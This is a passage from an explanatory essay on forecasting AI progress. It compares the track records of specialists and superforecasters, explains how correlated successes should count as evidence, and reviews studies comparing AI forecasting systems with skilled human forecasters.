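| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the specialists' view by the product of the ratios, 65 to 1. If all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, they are closer to a single result, and the ratio is between 2 and 4. The lower range is much more believable, because a period of fast progress raises the scores of everyone who expected it, whatever their reasons.

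The specialists may also have been optimistic about technology in general. Climate specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Specialists were also further off on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields they expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did, and the same tendency happened to help specialists on AI. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

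A forecaster can use a record like this to decide how much weight to give each view. Suppose one adviser assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim about month-long projects and another assigns it 0.3. If she trusts them equally at first, her own probability is 0.55. If the record then favors the first adviser by 3 to 1, she gives that adviser three quarters of the weight, and her probability rises to 0.68. If she treated correlated successes as independent, the ratio would be 65 to 1 and her probability would rise to 0.79.

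### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

That calculation assumes that people who forecast last year's benchmarks accurately will also be accurate about 2029. There is little evidence for this. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

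As Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If both give the same probability to next year's results, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the results can't favor either view. A better test would use questions on which they disagree, such as how often companies will hand week-long projects to AI in 2027.

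Simple rules also have good records. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. This is a good reason to start from a trend when forecasting a year or two ahead. Over ten years, the main question is whether the trend will break, and a formula that never predicts a break scores well every year until one happens.

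### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, and by late 2026 the best roughly matched skilled people on standard questions about politics, economics and current events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the systems might be copying those prices.

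Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the first problem, because people and AI systems answer the same current questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Neither lead in 2026 was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two sides are equal. For the spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

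These results may not extend to questions about AI progress. Alexander thinks AI is an anomaly where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though some of the experts he spoke to disagreed. An AI system that matches superforecasters may also share their mistakes, and superforecasters have consistently underestimated the speed of AI progress. Copying market forecasts also helps less here, since few people trade on what AI will be able to do in 2029.

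Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built questions from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Six models did little better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen, and they predicted dates that were too late. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o given the same information.

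GPT-4o dates from 2024, so comparing it with people reveals little about current systems. The test's design also partly explains the late dates. It included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for some of them taking until 2030 would be too late on average. One question that Wu and colleagues asked in advance doesn't have this problem. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

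A forecaster who wants an AI system's opinion on month-long projects could ask it now for probabilities on about twenty AI milestones due in 2027, write down her own, and score both sets at the end of that year. With twenty correlated questions, she could detect only a very large difference in skill between herself and the system, but she would learn whether it tends to err in the same direction as she does.
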